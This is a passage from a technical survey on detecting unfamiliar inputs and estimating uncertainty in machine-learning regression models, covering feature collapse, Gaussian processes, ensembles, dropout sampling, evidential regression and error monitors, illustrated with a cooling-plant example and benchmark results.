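| Refractive index | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Shear modulus | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Phonon frequency | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the last three properties, the probes did no better than chance even when the two groups of materials had very different compositions, so the embeddings had lost a difference that was present in the inputs. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus, for instance, from coarse quantities such as density and average bond stiffness, without preserving the details of composition. For the first two properties, the embeddings contained some information that the detectors did not use.

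Losing a difference between inputs does no harm if the difference doesn't affect the prediction's accuracy. In the 153 settings where the network's error was larger on out-of-distribution (OOD) materials than on in-distribution ones, detection improved as the gap in error grew. For the best detector, this gap explained 45% of the variation in AUROC. The detectors were still weak filters. Rejecting the highest-scoring inputs first gave at most 37% of the improvement over random rejection that rejecting the worst predictions first would give.

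Deep kernel learning applies a Gaussian process to a network's embeddings. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows that the method's training objective itself encourages collapse. The objective includes a penalty that shrinks with the determinant of the kernel matrix, the table of correlations between training examples. For two examples with correlation k, the determinant is 1 − k², which is 0.99 when k is 0.1 but only 0.02 when k is 0.99. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving embeddings together. Unfamiliar inputs may then end up among the training examples, where the Gaussian process's predicted variance is low.

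### Layers that preserve distance

One remedy is to require that distances between embeddings stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs:

L × d(x, x′) ≤ d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ U × d(x, x′)

Here h(x) is the embedding of x, and L and U are positive constants. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that the lower bound prevents collapse and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing drastic changes in the embedding.

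Residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to the input instead of replacing it, can help a network preserve distances between inputs. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) sets out the argument. If g changes by at most c per unit of distance, and c is below 1, the layer multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Spectral normalisation limits c by dividing each layer's weights by the most they can stretch any input. The guarantee weakens with depth. If c is 0.5, ten layers could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold.

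Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the remedy on networks trained to classify small photographs, using images of house numbers as the OOD inputs. AUROC rose from 0.498 to 0.959 for one form of deep kernel learning and from 0.876 to 0.958 for another. But the constrained and unconstrained versions also used different architectures. An ordinary network with the better architecture and no constraint reached 0.932, so the constraint may account for only part of the improvement.

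The theoretical guarantee did not cover these networks either. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the normalisation limit to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the argument above holds only for c below 1. They also acknowledge that steps that reduce an image's resolution do not preserve distance, and that the resulting uncertainty may be wrong.

In a regression test from the same paper, the model predicted how much each of about 750 people in a data set would benefit from a treatment, and referred the most uncertain cases to an expert. With 10% of cases referred, the error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when the same number were referred at random. On a harder version with covariate shift and half the cases referred, the error was 1.05, compared with 1.63 for random referral. This test is more relevant to a monitor than separating photographs from house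 numbers, because it measures the accuracy of the predictions that remain in use.

Preserving distance requires choosing which distance to preserve. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable measure can be hard to choose for inputs with many dimensions. A network that preserved distances between raw plant readings would also preserve the effect of the faulty humidity sensor, which the embedding was supposed to reduce.

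*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) recommends testing for collapse directly on chosen features. In the plant, engineers could simulate readings from burst pipes and check whether their embeddings differ from those of normal readings. They could also check the raw readings alongside the embedding score. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats collapse as an obstacle to estimating uncertainty from a single pass through a network.

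### Distance in the variables a model uses

Another approach keeps the original variables but selects and weights them according to the fitted model. *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2025) introduces such a method, outPro, for regression and for survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. Like the dissimilarity index, outPro weights variables by importance, but it also uses the model's structure to choose the training examples for comparison.

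The method starts from a random forest and selects the variables that carry information about the outcome. Each tree places the new input in a group defined by limits on some variables, such as flow above 50 and pressure below 6. outPro removes the limit on one important variable at a time and records which training examples fall inside the enlarged group. An example that is close to the input in every important variable appears often, whichever limit is missing. Its weight is

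W = n × the sum of pₛ(1 − pₛ) over the important variables s

where n is its total number of appearances and pₛ is the share of them that came from removing the limit on variable s. With three variables, an example that appears once for each has n = 3 and a weight of 2. An example that appears for only two of them has n = 2 and a weight of 1. outPro takes the examples with the highest weights, usually 50 or more, and averages their distances to the new input.

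The default distance multiplies the differences in the important variables, each raised to the power of that variable's importance, so a close match in one variable can offset a large difference in another. With two equally important variables, differences of 0.01 and 4 standard deviations give √(0.01 × 4) = 0.2, while differences of 0.5 in both give 0.5. Lu and Ishwaran's statement that the distance stays low only when the input is close in all the important variables is therefore not quite right. The Manhattan version, which adds the weighted differences, does not have this problem.

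Lu and Ishwaran compared outPro with 11 other methods in three sets of tests, each repeated 100 times:

- In simulated data with ten variables, five of which affected the outcome, outPro ranked best when the shift was half a standard deviation or less. Other methods came close for larger shifts.
- In 61 regression data sets with 10 to 124 variables, outPro ranked best when the artificial anomalies broke the correlations between variables or went beyond their ranges. The plain Mahalanobis distance ranked best when values became more extreme within their ranges.
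- In five genetic data sets with 78 to 240 patients and 475 to 881 genes each, outPro ranked best overall. The plain Mahalanobis distance could not be computed, because there were more genes than patients.

The Mahalanobis distance had an advantage in the test it won, because Lu and Ishwaran used that distance to decide which inputs counted as anomalies. Other parts of the design favoured outPro. Lu and Ishwaran disturbed only variables important for prediction, so the tests did not show whether outPro avoids false alarms when an irrelevant variable shifts. In the simulated data, an input counted as an anomaly only if a variable left the interval from 0 to 1. A simple range check would have caught every anomaly, with false alarms on about 1% of ordinary inputs, but they did not include one in the comparison.

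Lu and Ishwaran also applied outPro to a survival model for 6,142 patients with oesophageal cancer. They held out patients with deep tumours and affected lymph nodes, and scored how unusual they were compared with everyone else. The average score fell as they restricted the held-out group to patients with more nodes removed. For patients with at least seven affected nodes, it dropped below the 95th percentile only at about 30 nodes removed. Lu and Ishwaran suggest that surgeons aim to remove about 30 nodes when they suspect a deep tumour. The score measures resemblance to other patients, not the benefit of surgery, so the main support for this target comes from the survival data and from earlier studies that recommended removing 29 to 50.

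### How often each neuron has been in a similar state

Neuron activation coverage compares the state of each neuron in a network with its states on familiar data. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted it from classification to regression. They define a neuron's state as

state = σ( z × ∂L/∂z )

where z is the neuron's output, L is the Mahalanobis distance between the network's prediction and its average prediction, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The state therefore reflects both how active the neuron is and how strongly it affects the prediction's distance from the average.

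Before deployment, engineers build a histogram of each neuron's states on familiar data. At run time, a neuron gets a recognition score of 1 if its current state was common in that data, and a lower score if it was rare. If a histogram density of 2 or more counts as common, a density of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The method averages the scores within each layer, adds the layer averages, and takes the reciprocal of the sum as the uncertainty. For a single layer of two neurons that score 1 and 0.25, the average is 0.625 and the uncertainty is 1.6, compared with 1 if both states were common.

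Franke and colleagues tested neuron coverage on ten regression data sets. To create out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, they raised every variable by about four standard deviations. In six of the ten data sets, the neuron coverage score correlated better with the OOD label than two established measures of uncertainty did. Both of those measures need ten predictions for each input, while neuron coverage needs only one network and one prediction, plus the derivatives.

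The shift was so large, and affected so many variables, that a range check would probably have flagged nearly all of the shifted inputs. The test does not show how well neuron coverage would detect a subtler change, such as a leak that lowers pressure by 0.3 bar. Franke and colleagues also tuned the method's settings on artificial OOD data made for that purpose, and a plant may not have such data for its real faults.

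On ordinary inputs, neuron coverage had the weakest correlation with squared prediction error in seven of the ten data sets. Franke and colleagues see this as evidence that the score responds specifically to unfamiliar inputs. It also means that a low score gives an operator little evidence that a prediction is accurate.

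## Uncertainty computed from the model itself

Some models compute a standard deviation with each prediction instead of relying on a separate distance score. It is in the same unit as the output, so the cooling plant's operator might read 77 ± 4 °C. A Gaussian process calculates this standard deviation directly from the correlation between the new input and the training inputs. Ordinary neural networks don't have this calculation built in, so researchers have developed several ways to imitate it.

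### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the true outputs at any set of inputs as jointly normally distributed. Before any data arrive, every output has the same mean, here zero, and the same prior variance v. The kernel sets the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. Conditioning on the training outputs then gives a normal distribution for the output at a new input:

mean = kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

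variance = v − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

The vector y lists the training outputs, K holds the kernel value for every pair of training inputs, and k holds the kernel values between the new input and each training input. The measurement noise has variance σ², and I is the identity matrix. The variance of the prediction is v minus the amount that the training data explain. If the new input is uncorrelated with every training input, k is all zeros and the variance of the prediction is v.

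For a Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and one noise-free training point, the predicted mean at a new input is r × y and the variance is 1 − r². Here y is the training output, and r = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)) is the correlation between the function's values at the two inputs, where d is the distance between them and ℓ is the length scale.

| Distance from the training point | Correlation r | Variance | Standard deviation |
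|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 ℓ | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 1 ℓ | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 2 ℓ | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If the prior standard deviation of the outlet temperature is 5 °C, the prediction's standard deviation is 2.4 °C at half a length scale and 4.0 °C at one length scale. It approaches but never exceeds 5 °C at greater distances.

The formula for the mean contains the training outputs y, but the formula for the variance does not. For a given kernel, the variance is the same whether the training outputs form a smooth curve or jump about, so it does not show whether the kernel suits the problem. The Gaussian process fitted earlier to eleven points on y = x² has a length ℓ of 0.2. With a prior variance of 1, its variance at x = 3 is practically 1, the highest possible value, and its mean has returned to zero. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −2 to 2, but the true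 value is 9.

Modellers usually fit ℓ and v to the training outputs, which tests these settings only where there are data. In the preprint *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) show how much the intervals can depend on the kernel. They trained Gaussian processes to estimate wear in a ship's gas turbine at speeds up to 21 knots and tested them at 24 to 27 knots. With the type of kernel used above, the 95% intervals contained every true value, but on average they were twice as wide as the whole range of values in the data set. Rougher kernels, chosen because they did better on held-out data from the lower speeds, gave intervals that contained only 80% of the true values. Choosing the kernel in the same way for a data set on the heating of buildings raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

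The computation required for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training points, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as much. Lawal and colleagues used the exact method for up to 2,000 training points and an approximation based on 200 representative points for larger sets.

### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, engineers train several copies of a network on the same data, each from different random initial values. The average of the copies' predictions is the output, and their spread is the uncertainty. If each member also estimates the noise in the data, the two parts add up:

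total variance = variance of the members' predictions + average of the members' noise variances

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes ensembles as the de facto standard for neural networks, although their advantage narrows when their members are properly calibrated.

The three formulas that fitted the cooling plant almost equally well can serve as a small ensemble.

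| Reading | Outputs of the three formulas (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: flow 50, pressure 6 | 77, 77, 77 | 0 |
| Burst pipe: flow 55, pressure 2 | 66.5, 75.5, 89 | 9.2 |
| High flow: flow 75, pressure 8.5 | 69.5, 69.5, 69.5 | 0 |

The ensemble detects the burst pipe because the formulas weight flow and pressure differently. The formulas give identical outputs at a flow of 75, far outside the training range, because flow and pressure keep their usual relation. If the true temperature there were 60 °C, every member's prediction would be 9.5 °C too high, but the ensemble would show no uncertainty.

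An ensemble typically fails when its members agree on the same wrong answer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement doesn't explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs. It helps detect unfamiliar inputs only if the members respond differently to them, which engineers have to check by experiment.

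Ensemble members may share errors for two reasons. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that members built from ReLU units extrapolate in the same direction, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. The drift towards the average training output that Kang and colleagues found would have a similar effect, since that average is the same for every member.

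Rocha and colleagues tested this on an artificial wave pattern. A model that had recovered the exact formula could predict the outputs for 56.3% of the distant test inputs from the training data alone. Ensembles made wrong predictions on those inputs with low estimated uncertainty. Distance-based scores also did badly, because they assigned the same predictable inputs the highest uncertainty.

Ensemble members can share errors even when the inputs aren't unusual. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks on 85 simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier and tested them on five more from the same set. The thicknesses of the beam's two parts varied between simulations. For each test simulation, Chavare tracked the displacement of one point on the beam over 101 time steps and drew a band of two standard deviations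 around the ensemble's average. Such a band should contain about 95% of the true values, but nine of the ten networks shared the same bias, and in one simulation the band contained only 5%.

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the training, storage and computation of a single one. Running the members in parallel saves time but not computation.

### Dropout sampling

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Normally, all the units stay on after training. Dropout sampling keeps switching units off at random during use and repeats each prediction, for example 50 times. The method outputs the average of the repeats and uses their spread as the uncertainty, treating each random selection of units as a member of an ensemble.

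Suppose a network's output is 70 °C plus contributions of 3 and 4 °C from two units in its last inner layer, and dropout with a rate p of 0.1 applies only to those units. Each contribution disappears in 10% of the repeats, and the network divides the surviving ones by 0.9 to keep the average at 77 °C. The variance is then

p / (1 − p) × (3² + 4²) = 2.8

which is a standard deviation of 1.7 °C. An unfamiliar input that doubles both contributions also doubles the standard deviation, to 3.3 °C. An input that halves them, like the shrinking signals that Kang and colleagues describe, lowers it to 0.8 °C. The spread in this example depends on the size of the signals in the network, so an input far from the training data can get a smaller uncertainty than a familiar one.

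The dropout rate also matters, since the spread vanishes as the rate approaches zero. Chavare used a version that learns the rates during training. On the same five crash simulations, its bands contained every true displacement and were 13 to 15 mm wide on average, compared with typical peak displacements of about 180 mm. Complete coverage suggests the bands were, if anything, too wide. Five simulations are too few to show that dropout is generally more reliable than an ensemble, and the experiment did not test distribution shift.

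Dropout sampling requires training only one network but running it many times per input. Chavare's dropout network took about 2.6 hours to train, while the ten ensemble members took about ten hours on a faster processor. Dropout sampling also makes a deterministic model's output vary slightly from run to run, unless engineers reuse the same random selections for every input.

### Last-layer and curvature methods

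Curvature methods take a single trained network and estimate how far its coefficients could change before it fits the training data much worse. The data determine a coefficient well if changing it raises the training loss steeply, but if the loss stays nearly flat, many values fit about equally well.

The Laplace approximation turns this into a variance. It treats the coefficients as normally distributed around their trained values, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The uncertainty in the coefficients then gives each prediction a variance of

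gᵀ H⁻¹ g

where g lists how much the prediction changes per unit change in each coefficient.

For example, the model y = w × x has one coefficient. With four training inputs at x = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, H is 4 / 0.5², or 16, so the standard deviation of w is 0.25. Here g equals x, so the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.25 at x = 1 and 2.5 at x = 10.

For a network with a million coefficients, H has a trillion entries and would take 4 TB at four bytes each. Engineers therefore simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer. In a regression network, this layer is usually a linear model whose inputs are the embedding. Its variance is then a form of leverage, computed on the embedding instead of the raw readings. For an embedding of 512 numbers, the matrix takes about 1 MB, and each prediction needs only one pass through the network.

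In the cooling plant, this variance would rise at a flow of 75, where the three formulas agree, because leverage grows with distance from the centre of the data in every direction. With thousands of training readings, the variance might still be small. Like the standard error of a linear model, it is also valid only if the model has the right form.

Last-layer methods fail when the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as training inputs, although distance-preserving layers reduce this risk. Applying the approximation to the whole network avoids relying on a single embedding, but it covers only weights close to the trained values. Training an ensemble may produce very different networks that fit the data equally well.

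### Evidential regression

Evidential regression is the cheapest of these methods, since it needs one network and one pass. The network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β. The first is the prediction, and the others give two variances:

noise variance = β / (α − 1)

model variance = β / (ν × (α − 1))

The model variance represents epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about the model that more data could reduce. The output ν acts like a count of observations, so doubling it halves the model variance. Training adjusts the four outputs to make the measured values as likely as possible.

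The trouble is that the measured values do not determine both variances. For a given γ and α, their likelihood depends only on β × (1 + 1/ν), and many pairs of β and ν give the same result. With α = 3:

| ν | β | β × (1 + 1/ν) | Noise variance | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The total variance is 1.25 in every row, but the model variance, which is meant to reveal unfamiliar inputs, varies by a factor of four. Adding a penalty term to the loss can determine how much of the total is model variance, but that amount then depends on the penalty the engineer chose.

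Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for classification, regression and counts in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* According to *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), one of their theorems shows that the type of loss common in evidential regression has no unique optimum. Jürgens and colleagues also find that the resulting uncertainty is relative, not absolute. An engineer might use it to compare two inputs, but not as an estimate of the error in degrees.

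*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that there seems to be no loss function that would train a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. It attributes this to training, which compares a distribution over possible distributions with a single measured value. It argues that learning this kind of uncertainty requires a prior assumption, which affects the resulting estimate.

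*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to search results, accepts the theoretical criticism but cites the view that the method can still be a useful heuristic.

A runtime monitor that uses ν and β has a further problem because the network outputs them too. At an input unlike the training data, they are extrapolations that training has not tested, just like the predicted temperature. The same applies to any network that outputs its own noise variance.

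### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Another approach measures how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. In *SmOOD* (2022), Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues developed it with engineers at the aircraft maker Bombardier. Their networks replace a slow simulation that calculates an aircraft's maximum take-off weight, time to climb and required runway length from 15 design variables. The simulation's outputs mostly vary smoothly with the design, so unusual sensitivity in the network suggests an error.

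SmOOD has four steps:

1. Train the network and find its errors on validation designs. Designs with an error above a margin derived from the validation errors count as "out-of-distribution".
2. Make small random changes to each validation design and compute four numbers: the average and the variance of the resulting change in output, and two similar figures for the network's derivatives.
3. Train a classifier to recognise the designs with large errors from these four numbers.
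4. In use, send any design that the classifier flags to the full simulation.

If the output rises by 2 per unit of input and the random changes to the input are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the average size of the change in output is 0.1. In a region ten times as steep, it is 1.

Ben Braiek and colleagues trained on 2,259 designs and tested on 1,960.

| Predicted quantity | Test designs with large errors | Share of these that SmOOD flagged | Share of flagged designs with large errors | Fall in overall error after rerunning flagged designs |
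|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 1.2% | 91% | 72% | 47% |
| Time to climb | 5.3% | 93% | 70% | 45% |
| Runway length | 1.1% | 73% | 76% | 12% |

The full simulation took almost three hours for the test designs. The network, SmOOD and the simulations of flagged designs together took between 2 and 13 minutes. The percentages for weight and runway length are uncertain because each is based on only about 20 designs with large errors.

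The same study tested whether a Gaussian process's standard deviation could identify designs with large errors. The standard deviation was no higher for those designs than for the rest, and its median was slightly lower. Bombardier's engineers said they had seen such overconfidence before.

This result is consistent with the variance formula. The designs were sampled evenly across the whole range of each variable, so a design with a large error was not necessarily far from the training data. The time to climb changes abruptly between some similar designs, and a variance based on distance cannot reflect that. Despite its name, SmOOD is therefore closer to an error detector than to a test of novelty.

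The method may work less well on inputs far from the training data. There, a ReLU network follows a straight line, so its sensitivity becomes constant and can look as smooth as it did in training. A linear model has the same sensitivity everywhere, which would make the method useless. The classifier also learned only from validation designs, so it would be extrapolating on remote inputs too.

### Tests under distribution shift

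In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested ten methods on networks that estimate a number from a small image. They used eight data sets and four variants of those sets. Each method had to return intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. The researchers adjusted the intervals so that exactly 90% did so on validation images, then applied the methods to test images, most of which differed from the training images in a known way.

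The table gives the coverage of the five methods that return an interval for every image, including ensembles and conformal intervals.

| Quantity estimated | Difference between training and test images | Coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells, artificial images | None | About 90% |
| Number of cells, artificial images | 50–150 cells in training, 1–200 in the test | About 59% for one type of ensemble |
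| Wealth of an area, from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–89% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Little, because the split was random | 82–89% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Contracted hearts in training, filled hearts in the test | 60–80% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Austria in training, Australia in the test | At most about 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals | Mostly 55–70% |
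| Area of buildings, from aerial images | American cities in training, rural Europe in the test | At most about 81% |

No method reached 90% on any of the six real data sets. Ensembles did best overall, but they were still overconfident.

The other five methods could decline to make a prediction. One rejected images whose embeddings had a low density under a Gaussian mixture. In the second cell test, this raised a single network's coverage from 54% to 89%, but it rejected 46% of the images. On the heart images, it rejected 29% and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%, so most of the errors must have been on images it accepted.

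Lawal and colleagues recently confirmed this overconfidence on engineering data. They tested 12 methods on seven data sets, using 95% intervals and two degrees of shift. Under the soft shift, test inputs were concentrated at one end of the training range. In five data sets, the hard shift required extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. In the other two, the inputs largely overlapped with the training data, but their relation to the output changed.

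| Method | Coverage without shift (target 95%) | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Average width under hard shift, as a share of the output's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Dropout sampling | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |

Average coverage under the hard shift ranged from 40% to 75% across the 11 methods that always return an interval. The type of shift affected coverage more than the method did, with averages of 46% in the five extrapolation tests and 81% in the other two. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports a similar drop when a model of steel strength was tested on data from a source not included in its training. The model's 90% intervals contained only 37.6% of the true values, a shortfall of 52.4 percentage points.

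The newer results do not support the earlier ranking, in which ensembles came first. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference between methods under the hard shift, although with seven data sets they could have detected only a large one. Neither benchmark included curvature methods or evidential regression.

Relative to the other methods, the Gaussian process did worst on data from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian street. Readings from before December were used for training and later ones for testing. At most 1.6% of the later readings were outside the training range of any one variable, but winter weather and ageing had changed how the readings related to the true values, a form of concept shift. Because the inputs still resembled the training data, the Gaussian process's variance rose little and its intervals stayed too narrow. They covered only about 71% of the true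 values, the lowest share of any method apart from a closely related one.

Choosing settings by their performance on held-out training data did not help under the hard shift either. Settings that improved the intervals on that data were no more likely than the defaults to improve them outside the training data.

Under the hard shift, the width of the ensemble's intervals still correlated with the actual error, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the data sets. An engineer could use the width to decide which predictions to check first, even when the intervals were too narrow. Widening every interval by the same factor would preserve this ranking, but finding the right factor requires measured outputs from the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted to the original data would be large enough.

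## Turning a distance score into a decision

A distance score helps a monitor only if predictions tend to be worse where the score is higher. Engineers can check this on examples with known outputs before they choose a threshold. If the relation is weak, no threshold will separate good predictions from bad ones.

### Near, far, right and wrong

A model's output can be right or wrong whether the input is near the training data or far from it. All four combinations occur at the cooling plant, where the permitted error is 2 °C.

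| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | Flow is 50 and pressure 6, and the true temperature is close to the output of 77 °C | A valve has just changed over, and the output is 20 °C off, although the training data contain similar readings |
| Far from the training data | The humidity sensor reads six standard deviations too high, but the temperature estimate hardly depends on humidity | Flow is 75, and the output is 69.5 °C when the true temperature is 60 °C |

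A monitor that rejects every distant input misses the valve error and raises a false alarm about humidity. Someone can also craft an input that looks typical but makes the model give a wrong output.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards rather than by the out-of-distribution inputs it finds. They call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope. Two models trained on the same data can have different scopes, so the best monitor for one may not be best for the other.

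Guérin and colleagues tested the argument on image classifiers in 54 scenarios, each pairing one of two networks with one of 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. In most scenarios, this detector missed more than 7% of the networks' errors, because the networks also misclassified some familiar images. It also rejected many correct predictions on images that were only blurred, brightened or otherwise altered. When they compared six real monitors, the ranking for finding OOD images differed from the ranking for finding errors.

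The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends heavily on how many of the inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones. In a test with 1,000 of each, the detector catches 600 of 650 errors, or 92%. In a plant where only 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it catches 60 of 555 errors, or 11%.

Judging monitors by errors is difficult mainly because nobody can collect examples of errors on unforeseen inputs. Dario and colleagues, three of whom helped make the original argument, call the definition of a model's scope "purely theoretical" because it requires the true output for every possible input. A distance score requires only the training inputs, so it can flag a fault that no engineer thought to test for.

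### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared both kinds of monitor on a network that draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a wrong box. To be correct, a box had to share at least 70% of the combined area of the two boxes with the true one. The team tested three monitors:

- The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the approach that the system was designed for.
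- The input monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The error monitor compares values inside the network with the ranges they had during correct detections in training.

The first test used 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them.

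| Monitor | Errors caught, as a share of all images | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the model would have made errors on about 20% of the rejected images. The operating-conditions and input monitors did little better than that, so on ordinary images their scores had almost no relation to error. The error monitor was clearly better than chance but detected only a fifth of the errors.

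The results were very different on corrupted images. With the mildest of three levels of added noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of images. The input monitor caught all of these errors, while the error monitor caught only 12%. But the input monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, including nearly all of those the network handled correctly. On images with a medium level of frosted blur, the input monitor caught only 16% of the errors, no more than the error monitor did.

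Dario and colleagues recommend running the input monitor first, then the error monitor on the inputs it accepts. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable in rare conditions such as heavy noise. They conclude that in ordinary use the monitors still reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical systems.

### How well scores predict regression errors

de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, developed a score called RETRO, which combines distance with a check on the output. They first remove the 10% of training examples on which the model has its largest errors. In the plant, this would probably remove the valve changeovers, so the next changeover would no longer have close neighbours to make it look safe. The score is then

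R = −( β × d₁ + (1 − β) × d₂ )

where d₁ is the average distance to the nearest remaining examples, d₂ is the gap between the model's output and those examples' average true output, and β is usually 0.5. Scores closer to zero are better. If d₁ is 0.3 and the neighbours' average temperature is 77 °C, an output of 78 °C scores −0.65 and an output of 85 °C scores −4.15. The balance between the two parts depends on the units of the output, so engineers should scale it first.

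Better RETRO scores went with smaller errors in all 117 combinations of 13 data sets and nine models. The average correlation was −0.56, which explains about 31% of the variation in error. The correlation was weaker for tree models, averaging −0.39 to −0.47. A tree can only output averages of training outputs, so d₂ stays small even when the output is wrong.

For most of the data sets, de Bie and colleagues created the distribution shift artificially by pushing important variables beyond their training range, which is easy to detect. For the three data sets with a natural division, such as training on white wines and testing on red ones, the correlation under shift ranged from −0.02 to −0.95, depending on the data and the model. An engineer therefore has to measure this correlation for the model in question. De Bie and colleagues also warn that a prediction can be trustworthy by their score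 and still be wrong.

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, use density instead of distance to neighbours. They place a small bump on each training example and add up the bumps to get the density at any point. The dissimilarity of a new input is

d = 1 − (density at the new input) / (highest density at any training example)

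If the density is 0.02 at the new input and its highest value at any training example is 0.10, d is 0.8. The bumps have a limited width, so d is exactly 1 for any input outside all of them.

One study tested four kinds of model on four sets of materials data and one artificial set, holding out whole clusters of examples as unfamiliar inputs. A prediction counted as good if its error was smaller than the average deviation of the true outputs from their mean. This is a lenient standard, since a model that always predicted the mean would sometimes meet it.

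Error generally rose with dissimilarity. When Schultz and colleagues grouped predictions with similar values of d, a threshold on d perfectly separated low-error groups from high-error ones in 16 of 20 combinations of data and model. They acknowledge that this result may be too optimistic, because they chose each threshold using the same groups they tested it on.

Individual predictions were harder to classify. The team chose thresholds by the F1 score, which averages precision (the share of accepted predictions that are good) and recall (the share of good predictions that the monitor accepts). F1 was at least 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations, but a monitor can reach that level by accepting every prediction. For one superconductor model, 62% of the predictions were good, so accepting all of them gives an F1 of 0.77, the same value as in the results. In seven of the 20 combinations, the best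 threshold accepted nearly every prediction. The density score still ranked predictions better than chance in all 20, so a different threshold could have made use of that ranking.

The score was better at finding large errors than at separating small errors from tiny ones. On the artificial data, Schultz and colleagues lowered the permitted error of a random forest to a quarter of the original limit, and 97% of accepted predictions were still within it. When they lowered it to a hundredth, only 19% were. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies the method to online models of 33 materials properties, and these models label each new prediction as inside or outside the domain.

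Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, estimate the probability of a large error directly. Their rule flags an input x if

P( error > ε | x ) > γ

where ε is the permitted error and γ is the highest acceptable risk. They prove that no detector with the same false alarm rate could catch more errors, provided that the probability is exact. In practice they have to estimate it from the training data, so they train a further network to compensate for mistakes in the estimate.

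The tests covered eight data sets with three values of ε each, and every test was repeated ten times. To catch 90% of the bad predictions, even the best detectors had to flag about 10% to 70% of the good ones, depending on the data set and ε. The test examples came from random splits, so these false-alarm rates apply to finding errors among familiar inputs. The additional network usually performed only slightly better than using the estimated probability directly.

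### Choosing a threshold

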